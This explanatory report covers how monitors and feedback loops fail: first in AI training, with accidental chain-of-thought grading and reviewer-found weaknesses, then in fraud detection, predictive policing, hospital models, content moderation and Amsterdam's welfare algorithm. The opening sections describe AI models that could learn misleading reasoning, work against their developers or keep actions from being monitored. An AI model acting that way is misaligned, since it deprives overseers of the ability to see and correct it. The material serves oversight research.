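Developers are especially keen to protect the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes grading this reasoning directly as one of the clearest risks to monitoring, because the reward may teach a model to write misleading reasoning. OpenAI had done so by accident while training some recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*,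 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in a fraction of its training runs and traced it to configuration errors. Because such grading can happen by accident, developers need technical checks as well as a policy against it.

The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, include such a separation, under which the automated graders that score a model's work should not see its chain of thought, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Developers can still penalise harmful actions, and monitors can read the reasoning and alert people to investigate. Anthropic likewise modified the classifier it uses during reinforcement learning so that the classifier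 would not give the model an incentive to evade it.

Complete separation is hard to achieve. A developer that repeatedly adjusts the training after alerts and keeps whichever version raises the fewest alerts is still partly selecting models for how they appear to the monitor. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every task, but it could add up over many rounds.

Tests built from incidents have the same problem. OpenAI found that improving its model's performance on such tests also made it behave more safely in real use, which is a good reason to train for them. But after such training, a high score is weaker evidence of safety, so developers should hold back some incidents for the final check, as a bank does with its test customers.

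OpenAI now measures how well its monitors detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also proposed that developers meet standards for this before their models pass a first agreed limit on capability. OpenAI reports that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

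### How much outsiders have checked

OpenAI and Anthropic produced nearly all the evidence on these repairs, including OpenAI's replay test, Anthropic's transcript searches and the automated research. Both companies have an interest in showing that their repairs worked, so their admissions of failure are more credible than their reassurances.

Two outside reviewers, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October 2026. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents,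 with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

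## How a feedback loop can reinforce its own errors

A monitor can keep repeating a mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The monitor directs people where to look, they find breaches only where they look, and the next model is trained on what they find. If the first model focused too heavily on one group of customers, the new findings can seem to justify that focus.

### Two groups with the same breach rate

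Suppose a payment company has 10,000 customers who joined online and 10,000 who joined through a shop, and 5% of each group break its rules. Past reviews found 60 breaches among the online customers and 40 among the shop customers, perhaps only because an earlier manager distrusted online applications. The company can carry out 1,000 reviews a month and divides them between the two groups in proportion to the breaches already found.

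The online customers get 600 reviews, which find about 30 breaches, and the shop customers get 400, which find about 20. The totals are now 90 and 60, so the split is still 60/40. The company could continue like this for years and collect thousands of findings without learning that the two groups are equally risky.

Sending all 1,000 reviews to the leading group would be worse. The company would find about 50 breaches a month among online customers and none among shop customers. Once the 40 old findings were too old to train on, the data would contain no breaches among shop customers.

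The company could expose the 60/40 error by dividing findings by reviews, since 30 out of 600 and 20 out of 400 are both 5%. A model trained only on reviewed customers, including those whom reviewers cleared, makes this correction automatically. But a model that treats every unreviewed customer as innocent would learn breach rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, and rate online customers as 1.5 times as risky.

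Even a model that learns rates can go wrong if reviews of a group stop too early. Suppose the company's first 40 reviews of a new group find nothing, which would happen 13% of the time if the true rate were 5%. If the model then rates the group as safe and nobody reviews it again, the error is never corrected. Lasting errors are mostly the ones that make a group look safe, because a group that looks too risky gets more reviews, which tend to bring the estimate back down.

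Insurers commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and never those with the lowest, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025). This can make learning inconsistent, meaning that more data does not necessarily bring the model closer to the truth.

The remedy is to review some customers the model would not select. The company might reserve 50 of its 1,000 monthly reviews for this neglected group. If the group's true breach rate is also 5%, these reviews find as many breaches as they would have found elsewhere. If the true rate is 1%, the company finds about two fewer breaches a month. After six months, the reserved reviews would have found about 15 breaches in the first case and three in the second, enough to tell the two rates apart.

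### How a small difference grows

The loop can also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose 5.5% of shop customers and 5% of online customers break the rules. If reviews should match each group's share of the breaches, shop customers should get 52.4% of the reviews. The company starts with an even split and then divides each month's reviews in proportion to the breaches it has found in each group.

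If the company uses only the previous month's findings, the ratio of shop reviews to online reviews grows by 10% every month, because each group's findings depend on its breach rate multiplied by the number of reviews it already gets. The next table leaves out chance variation and compares this with a company that uses its whole history, starting with 50 past findings in each group.

| Time since the start | Shop customers' share of reviews, using last month's findings | Shop customers' share of reviews, using all findings |
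|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 54% |
| 2 years | 91% | 56% |
| 4 years | 99% | 57% |

Training on recent data, the usual defence against drift, makes the feedback loop much faster. Including older data slows the loop but also slows the model's response to real changes in behaviour.

### Predictive policing

The best-known studies of this loop concern police patrols. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Some neighbourhoods had 200 times as many reported drug arrests as others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Public health data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly.

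The Markup (2021) recounts that PredPol's algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol's maker has replied to such criticism that the software uses no data on race. That is a weak defence, because a program trained on arrest locations can reproduce a racial pattern without data on race.

Lum and Isaac also simulated police finding additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm recommended those places more and more strongly. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights organisation where Lum worked, adds that this would happen even if the original records were representative. Lum and Isaac did not use PredPol's actual predictions for any police force, so their study shows how the loop could work but not how often it has occurred.

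*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the effect mathematically. In its model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for one area and black for another. Each day, a random draw decides where the only police officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains a ball of that area's colour.

When the two areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 balls for one area and 40 for the other, the first area's share usually settles between 50% and 69%. When the crime rates differ, even at 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate.

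The theorem describes what happens eventually, which can take a very long time. In the basic urn, which keeps every ball, getting from an even split to 90/10 at those rates would take billions of recorded crimes. Ensign and colleagues' simulations concentrated all patrols in one area much sooner because they removed 1% of the balls each day and used crime rates that were further apart. PredPol also gives less weight to older crimes. The theorem is therefore a more realistic warning for systems that discard old data.

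Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that such reports cannot remove the error entirely, but their formula suggests they can remove most of it. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, and equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the second area would eventually receive 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes residents report crimes in proportion to their true frequency. For a bank, this strengthens the case for also training on police inquiries and branch referrals, though there may be too few of these to have the same effect.

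The researchers correct for this by discarding some of the discovered crimes. The more often the officer is sent to an area, the larger the share of its findings the program discards. For the payment company with equal breach rates, this means keeping 40% of the 30 online findings and 60% of the 20 shop findings, which leaves 12 of each. In simulations using PredPol's algorithm and Oakland's data, forecasts fluctuated wildly without the correction. With it, they stayed around the correct split, though they were still noisy.

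This correction would discard 26 of the payment company's 50 findings. If 95% of the company's reviews went to one group, it would keep only about five. Inverse-probability weighting makes the same correction without discarding any findings, but a few of them can then dominate the data. Both methods assume that reviewers are equally good at finding breaches in every group. If analysts escalate online customers more readily, the corrected data will still make those customers look riskier.

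### When predictions change behaviour

In the examples so far, the monitor changes only what people find, but it can also change what customers do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative because acting on them influences the outcome.

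Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when an organisation acts on that model. A model θ* is stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ*).

In other words, the model fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least an amount γ around the best settings, so that one model is clearly best. It must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at no more than β times the rate at which the model or the data change. Finally, a change of one unit in the model may move the data by at most ε, and

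ε < γ / β.

Each retraining then reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge.

Suppose a bank predicts what share of launderers will use cash and directs its reviews accordingly. Launderers notice and adapt, so the share using cash is 90% minus half the predicted share. A prediction of 80% leads to 50% using cash. The bank retrains and predicts 50%, which leads to 65%, and the next rounds give 57.5% and about 61%. The predictions settle at 60%. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If the share using cash instead fell by 1.2 points for every point the prediction rose, the predictions would swing further each time, and the bank would alternate between looking mostly for cash and mostly for transfers.

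A stable point is not necessarily a good one. The payment company's 60/40 split is stable because predicting that 60% of findings will come from online customers causes 60% to come from them. Any other split, including 100/0, is stable for the same reason. Each extra percentage point of reviews produces an extra percentage point of findings, so ε is exactly 1 and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

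Perdomo and colleagues show that, with a suitable loss and a small enough ε, every stable point lies close to the best model, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error on the data that result from deploying it. If those data are reviewers' findings, however, a monitor can have a very low error while missing a scheme that nobody reviews. The theorem is also of limited direct use to banks, because many of them use tree-based models and neural networks, which do not generally have strongly convex losses.

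*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that, in practice, people stop retraining when the updates become small. But if a bank's quarterly refresh hardly changes its model, the model may be accurate, or it may have settled into a loop that reinforces its own errors. The bank can tell which only by checking cases that the monitor did not select.

Customers may also respond to a monitor by leaving. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using products that work badly for them, and warns that a group could vanish from the data. Similarly, if a bank repeatedly questions customers who send money to relatives abroad, the innocent ones may move to another bank. A higher proportion of those who remain could then be money launderers, which would make the bank's suspicion appear justified. To detect this, the bank must record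 who leaves after a needless investigation, because its alert data will not contain them.

### When acting on an alert changes the label

Hospital simulations show two ways in which acting on a prediction can spoil later training data. In the first, a false alarm leads to the outcome it predicted. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays to simulate a model that predicts death. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, a simulated doctor who trusted it gave palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient died. That death then became a positive label in the next model's training data.

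If doctors always trusted the model, the share of survivors whom it wrongly flagged kept rising with each update. AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, stayed almost flat in one of the main tests, so a hospital that watched only AUC would have missed the problem. In another test, a model that nobody had updated since the 1990s did better than one retrained every year, although yearly retraining was much better without the loop. Retraining on only the latest year was one of the worst methods when the loop was present, which fits the pattern in the payment company's table.

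Something similar happens when an analyst escalates an innocent customer because the score is high. The problem is milder at a bank because a wrong escalation doesn't change whether the customer laundered money, and a second analyst can still correct the label. Analysts also don't accept every alert, and Adam and colleagues found that the error usually grew more slowly when doctors followed the model less often. They describe their simulation as a worst case.

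Their most effective remedy was to exclude all model-flagged cases from the new training data. A bank can't do that, because nearly all its positive labels come from alerts. It could instead choose 5% of alerts at random, exempt them from automatic closure and hide their scores from analysts. At the invented bank, which has 10,000 alerts a month and a triage model that closes half of them, the sample would be 500 alerts, including 250 that the model would otherwise have closed without review. The extra reviews would take less than one analyst's time, and the bank would get a steady supply of labels that the score had not influenced.

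The second problem arises when a model's warnings work. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated models with data from 130,000 hospital patients. If a model warns that a patient may die and treatment saves the patient, the record shows dangerous symptoms followed by a good outcome. A model later trained on such records learns to underestimate how dangerous those symptoms are.

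In one simulation, only 5% of the model's correct warnings saved a patient. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged still fell from 60% to 48% on average across all retrainings. Some of this drop may be due to another assumption in the simulation, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe died of neglect. With so few patients saved, these deaths could have changed about as many labels as the successful warnings did. The results are therefore better evidence that small changes to labels can do damage than that successful warnings alone cause this much of it.

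Preventing one outcome can also affect models that predict other outcomes. Preventing kidney injury prevented some later deaths, which made a new model for predicting death less accurate. The drop in accuracy was smaller than the drop caused by retraining.

How far this applies to compliance depends on when the label is created. When a payment-fraud system blocks a stolen card, the customer has no fraudulent charge to complain about. Suppose the system blocks 600 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, and the team counts a payment as fraud only if a customer complains. The 600 blocked payments enter the training data as legitimate, and the retrained model lets similar payments through. Customers complain about those payments, the next model blocks similar ones, and the cycle repeats. The same could happen if a company labelled an AI agent's actions by the harm they caused, because its monitor would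 stop many harmful actions in time and those actions would be labelled harmless.

Money-laundering monitors are less vulnerable. Vaid and colleagues distinguish models that predict a future event from those that diagnose a present condition, and treatment cannot change a diagnosis already made. A bank's monitor is closer to a diagnostic model, because analysts judge payments that have already happened and closing the account afterwards does not erase the report. Of the two hospital studies, the one by Adam and colleagues, with its false alarms, is therefore the closer parallel for a bank.

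The basic remedy is to record every intervention, so that the fraud team can tell a blocked payment from a harmless one. This is easy for software that blocks payments itself, but harder where people act on advice. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model this information as an extra feature, but the model came to rely on it too heavily. Removing the affected patients from the data left fewer examples of a rare outcome. Neither method fully restored performance.

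A fraud team can learn more by letting a few suspicious payments through at random. Suppose it would normally block 1,000 payments averaging €200, of which 600 are fraudulent. Releasing 2% of the 1,000 would let through about 12 frauds and cost about €2,400. A company could not reasonably do this with an AI agent's attempt to steal passwords, but it could let the attempt continue in a sealed test environment.

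### Offenders who adapt

Offenders have a stronger reason than other customers to respond to a monitor. Perdomo and colleagues treat such responses as a special case of performative prediction, in which each person changes their recorded features as long as the benefit outweighs the effort. A launderer can easily split a €9,900 cash deposit into five smaller ones, but building ten years of plausible trading history takes a lot of time and money. Features that are hard to fake should therefore remain useful longer.

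Retraining can make it more profitable for launderers to adapt to monitoring. Suppose they stop using cash because the bank watches it closely. Analysts then find little in their cash alerts. If the bank retrains its model on those recent dispositions, the bank is treating an effect of its monitoring as a sign that the monitoring was unnecessary. The model lowers the scores for cash, analysts shift their reviews to other transactions, and launderers can return to cash.

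Besides keeping old confirmed cases in its training data, the bank should continue to review a sample of customers who fit the old pattern. A hundred reviews a month would take less than a third of one analyst's time. Many will find nothing, so a manager who judges reviews only by their findings will be tempted to cancel them. The bank could also vary its cash limit at random between €7,000 and €10,000, so that nobody could safely stay just below it. However, that would produce more alerts on innocent customers and make individual alerts harder to explain.

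Unreviewed groups also become riskier as offenders adapt. If the payment company reviews only online customers, offenders have a reason to join through a shop. The breach rate among shop customers might rise from 5% to 8%, while the company's data would still contain no breaches by them.

Researchers find this difficult to test. Nahimana and Gaba point out that synthetic data cannot reproduce how offenders adapt, and public data on real laundering are scarce. A monitor may therefore perform better on a simulated bank than it would at a real one, because the simulated launderers never react to it.

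### Tests on fraud and moderation data

Recent work on fraud data usually tests only parts of the feedback loop. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates 500 batches of 1,000 payments, about 4% of them fraudulent. Three in ten payments belong to a segment, such as a geographic cluster, that is unrelated to fraud but stands in for a protected group. After batch 300, a retrained model starts to treat the segment as suspicious. It would score a payment with a 4% risk at about 8.8% if the payment is in the segment and 2.8% if it is not.

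The model's overall success at catching fraud barely changed, so a team that watched only the total would not have noticed the fault. The simulation shows how a fault could stay hidden, but not that feedback causes one, because the researchers inserted it themselves. Checking for such a fault requires confirmed outcomes for each group, which a card-fraud team would have only weeks later.

There seems to be no comparable public test with content moderation data. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems, which also get feedback mainly on the items they choose. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that adding this feedback to the training data strengthens the existing skew, and adding it to the test data biases the evaluation. A moderation team that tests each new model on posts the previous model flagged gets a biased evaluation for the same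 reason.

The team can avoid reinforcing these errors by testing on a held-out group of posts, chosen at random and judged by moderators who don't see the scores. At 30 seconds a post, judging 1,000 posts would take one person about a working day, far less time than a bank would need to investigate the same number of customers.

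## What measurements of deployed loops show

A random sample of cases can also show whether a feedback loop has improved a monitor already in use. The organisation saves a copy of the monitor before the first update. Later, it runs the saved and updated versions on the same cases, allowing each the same number of alerts, and reviewers judge a random sample of those cases without seeing either version's scores. If the updated version flags more of the cases that deserved an alert than chance would explain, the updates are the likely reason, because the cases and reviewers were the same for both versions.

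Comparing this year's results with last year's doesn't isolate the updates, because customers and offenders have changed too. If R is recall, the change over a year is

R(updated, now) − R(old, last year) = [R(updated, now) − R(old, now)] + [R(old, now) − R(old, last year)].

The first bracket is the effect of the updates. The second is how the monitor's performance would have changed without them, which the bank can measure only if it kept a copy of the monitor without the updates. In the earlier example, a new laundering method cut the invented bank's recall from 60% to 43%. If updates then raised recall by nine points to 52%, a before-and-after comparison would still show a fall of eight points.

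As in a shadow run, reviewers can concentrate on cases that only one version flags, and nobody acts on the frozen copy's alerts. If launderers change their methods in response to the updated monitor, both versions face the new methods, so the comparison leaves out that part of the loop's effect. To include it, a bank could randomly choose which branches get the update in January and which in July. In this staggered rollout, the branches waiting for the update show what would have happened without it. Launderers might move between branches, which would make the comparison less accurate.

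### Changes that look like improvement

A before-and-after comparison can also suggest that a system improved when it didn't. The simplest way to create this false improvement is to raise the alert threshold. As in the invented bank's case, this increases precision but makes the bank miss more customers who deserve investigation.

A change in the mix of cases can have a similar effect. Suppose 95% of a content monitor's spam removals are correct, as are 80% of its hate speech removals. If spam removals grow from half of the total to four-fifths, overall precision rises from 87.5% to 92%, even though the monitor is no better at recognising either. Separate precision figures for spam and hate speech would show this.

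Labels can change as well. If the hypothetical bank's analysts became more cautious and reported an extra 2% of the 9,400 innocent customers among its alerts, the number of alerts that appear justified would rise from 600 to 788. The monitor would seem to find 31% more suspicious customers even though it had not changed.

### HSBC's monitor

HSBC developed a machine-learning monitor with Google and piloted it in 2021. Celent's *Model Risk Manager of the Year 2023*, an award case study, describes it as the bank's primary transaction monitoring system. According to HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, the bank now finds two to four times more financial crime with the system and has 60% fewer false positives.

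Other accounts describe the first figure differently. Google Cloud (2023) called it "true positive risk" when Google launched its own version of the product in June 2023, and Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI* calls it "confirmed suspicious activity". Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, gave the clearest description. He told a conference that the bank had found more than twice as many SARs as under its old rules, and was finding them four times faster, according to *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025). If all these figures rest on SARs, "financial crime" overstates what the bank has counted, because SARs record suspicions.

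Accounts also differ on what fell by 60%. In an article on Google Cloud's website, HSBC itself describes the figure as a reduction in alerts. Suppose an old system raised 10,000 alerts that led to 500 reports, a precision of 5%, and a new one produces 1,000 reports. If alerts fell by 60%, the new system raises 4,000 and its precision is 25%. If false positives fell by 60%, from 9,500 to 3,800, it raises 4,800 alerts and its precision is about 21%.

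On either reading, HSBC's analysts have fewer alerts to review and file more reports. A new threshold alone can't explain both changes, because moving a threshold changes the number of alerts and reports in the same direction. Some of the extra reports could come from analysts filing more readily, but that would explain all of them only if analysts had become much more willing to file. The monitor therefore probably improved.

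The size of the improvement is much less certain. If the new system finds twice as many deserving cases in the same population, the old one must have missed at least half of them, and if it finds four times as many, at least three-quarters. A rule-based system could miss that many. But a bank can also file more reports because it has more customers, more staff or new instructions for analysts. Ranatunga said that machine learning was not the only reason for the results.

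Counting reports is normal practice. The Dutch Banking Association lists comparing a replacement monitor's SARs with those of the previous control as one way to follow the new monitor in production. For a whole monitoring programme, it recommends looking at a longer period, such as a year, and splitting the reports by risk and customer type. That split would show whether HSBC's extra reports cover many kinds of laundering or mostly one that is easy to find.

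HSBC made the measurements itself, and there seems to be no evaluation by a supervisor or in a peer-reviewed journal. HSBC (2026) announced a broader partnership with Google in June 2026 that includes work on financial crime, which suggests that the bank is satisfied with the product. If the bank had introduced the system one country at a time, it could have run a stronger test by comparing countries using the system with countries still using the rules.

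Even a perfect comparison of the rules with the model that replaced them would measure only what the bank gained from learning once from its past decisions, not whether the fifth retraining was better than the first.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos and sends many of them to human reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, reviewers decide each quarter that millions of flagged videos break no rule, and their decisions help train the software. When the pandemic sent reviewers home in 2020, YouTube let the software remove more videos by itself and accepted more mistakes, because the alternative was to leave more harmful videos online.

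Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that YouTube's video removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the figures for appeals.

| 2020 | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated videos as a share of removals |
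|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |

The share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of how often YouTube removed videos wrongly. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and people who think they have been treated unfairly are more likely to appeal. The share of wrongful removals in the second quarter was probably between 1.4% and 50%, too wide a range to be useful.

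The change between the quarters is more informative. Uploaders were only slightly more likely to appeal a removal in the second quarter (about 2.9%) than in the first (about 2.7%), yet twice as many of their appeals succeeded. This is good evidence that wrongful removals became more common. The appeals in each quarter don't correspond exactly to its removals, because uploaders have 30 days to appeal and some appeals fall into the next quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

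Besides losing reviewers, YouTube applied stricter automatic rules to violent extremism and child safety, where removals tripled, according to MyJoyOnline. Those rules, rather than the missing reviewers, may have caused some of the extra mistakes. YouTube intended both changes to keep more harmful videos offline, but the removal and appeal counts don't measure how many harmful videos the software still missed.

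The episode also tested only part of the feedback loop. Reviewers had been correcting the software's mistakes one video at a time, and as soon as the reviewers stopped, its mistakes reached the public. Any damage from training the software on fewer human decisions would have taken longer to appear.

### Meta's attempt to make fewer wrongful removals

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes. The company audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on user reports before acting.

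By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The reduction later exceeded 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, also fell by as much as 50%. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, halving its removals at the same error rate would also halve its mistakes, to 75. Cutting mistakes by 75%, to about 38, would also require lowering the error rate from 15% to about 7.5%. If American removals fell by half and Meta was counting mistakes rather than measuring the error rate, a 50% reduction in mistakes could have come entirely from removing less, while a 75% reduction would have required better decisions too.

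Prevalence is needed to judge whether Meta missed more violations. It is the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules, and Meta estimates it by labelling samples of what users see, so it includes posts that no monitor flagged. Meta reported little change in prevalence during 2025 for most kinds of content, but violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
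|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | Users shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the people who label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent content rose by more than a third. Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter directly to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken measures to counter the rise. For violent content, then, Meta made fewer wrongful removals but missed more violations, a tradeoff it had not intended.

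Bullying's share of views on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta blamed a spike in bullying posts in March, but weaker enforcement could also have let more of them spread. Social Media Today reports that the company's proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20% over three quarters. As a result, detection depended more on reports from the people being bullied, who had to see the posts first.

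The later figures are harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes most of that quarter's increases in violent content and nudity to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were too low. The published series doesn't show how much of the increase was real. Meta could have measured this by having the newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from the previous quarter.

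The same report gives Meta's first worldwide precision figures, above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision seems to have improved on Instagram. The gain on Facebook may be small, since the original estimate of one or two mistakes in ten already allowed for 90% precision.

Meta estimates precision by labelling a random sample of its removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label an item and a third may settle disagreements. A random sample is much better evidence than appeals, which uploaders choose to file. But the sample contains only removals, so a platform could raise its precision by leaving every doubtful post online. Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a software bug in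 late 2025 briefly caused wrongful removals to more than double.

Meta's most promising recent result is for nudity on Facebook, whose prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, while precision remained about the same. Meta credits language models that it used to find posts its older systems had missed. But it had announced in March 2026 that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so some of the fall could come from the new measurement. If the models that look for nudity and those that measure it miss the same posts, prevalence will look lower than it is.

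In another early test, Meta's newer AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). That would mean fewer missed violations and fewer false alarms. Meta ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in replacing reviewers, so an outside check on a random sample of posts would be useful.

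Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish some of this information, including how often complaints led them to reverse a decision, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year, and Meta moved its own transparency reports to the same schedule in 2026. Reversals have the same weakness as YouTube's appeals, and Article 15 does not specifically require an estimate of missed violations, so a platform could report fewer errors under the Act while leaving more illegal content online.

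### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tested its monitor more openly than any of these companies. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over caseworkers' job of screening welfare applications and choosing which to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more incorrect applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

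The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality.

| Share wrongly flagged, or flagged at all | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
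| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often they need investigation, a model generally can't equalise all of these measures. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

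To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among those who had not. The difference between the groups almost disappeared in testing, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction also increased the difference in the last row of the table and made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not considered.

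In mid-2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the pattern in the first test.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants needed investigation, and nothing else differed. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, which corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, in the training data. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 corrects for the lower rate among real applicants and gives odds of about 0.096, so an applicant at the threshold would have only about a 9%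 chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was too low, and the city could easily have raised it.

It is much less clear why the bias reversed. Chance may partly explain it. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the women's rate would be about 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both groups equally. The applicants may also have differed from those in the first test. Staff decided which flags were wrong, so a difference in how they judged men and women would also have looked like a difference in the model.

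A parallel review by caseworkers would have helped separate these explanations, but the published accounts differ on whether there was one. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse's analysis indicates that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, may explain this difference. Under the plan it describes, enforcement staff reviewed every application the model flagged, so their review was not independent of the model.

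The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but the city official responsible thought he could not justify continuing with a biased algorithm. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

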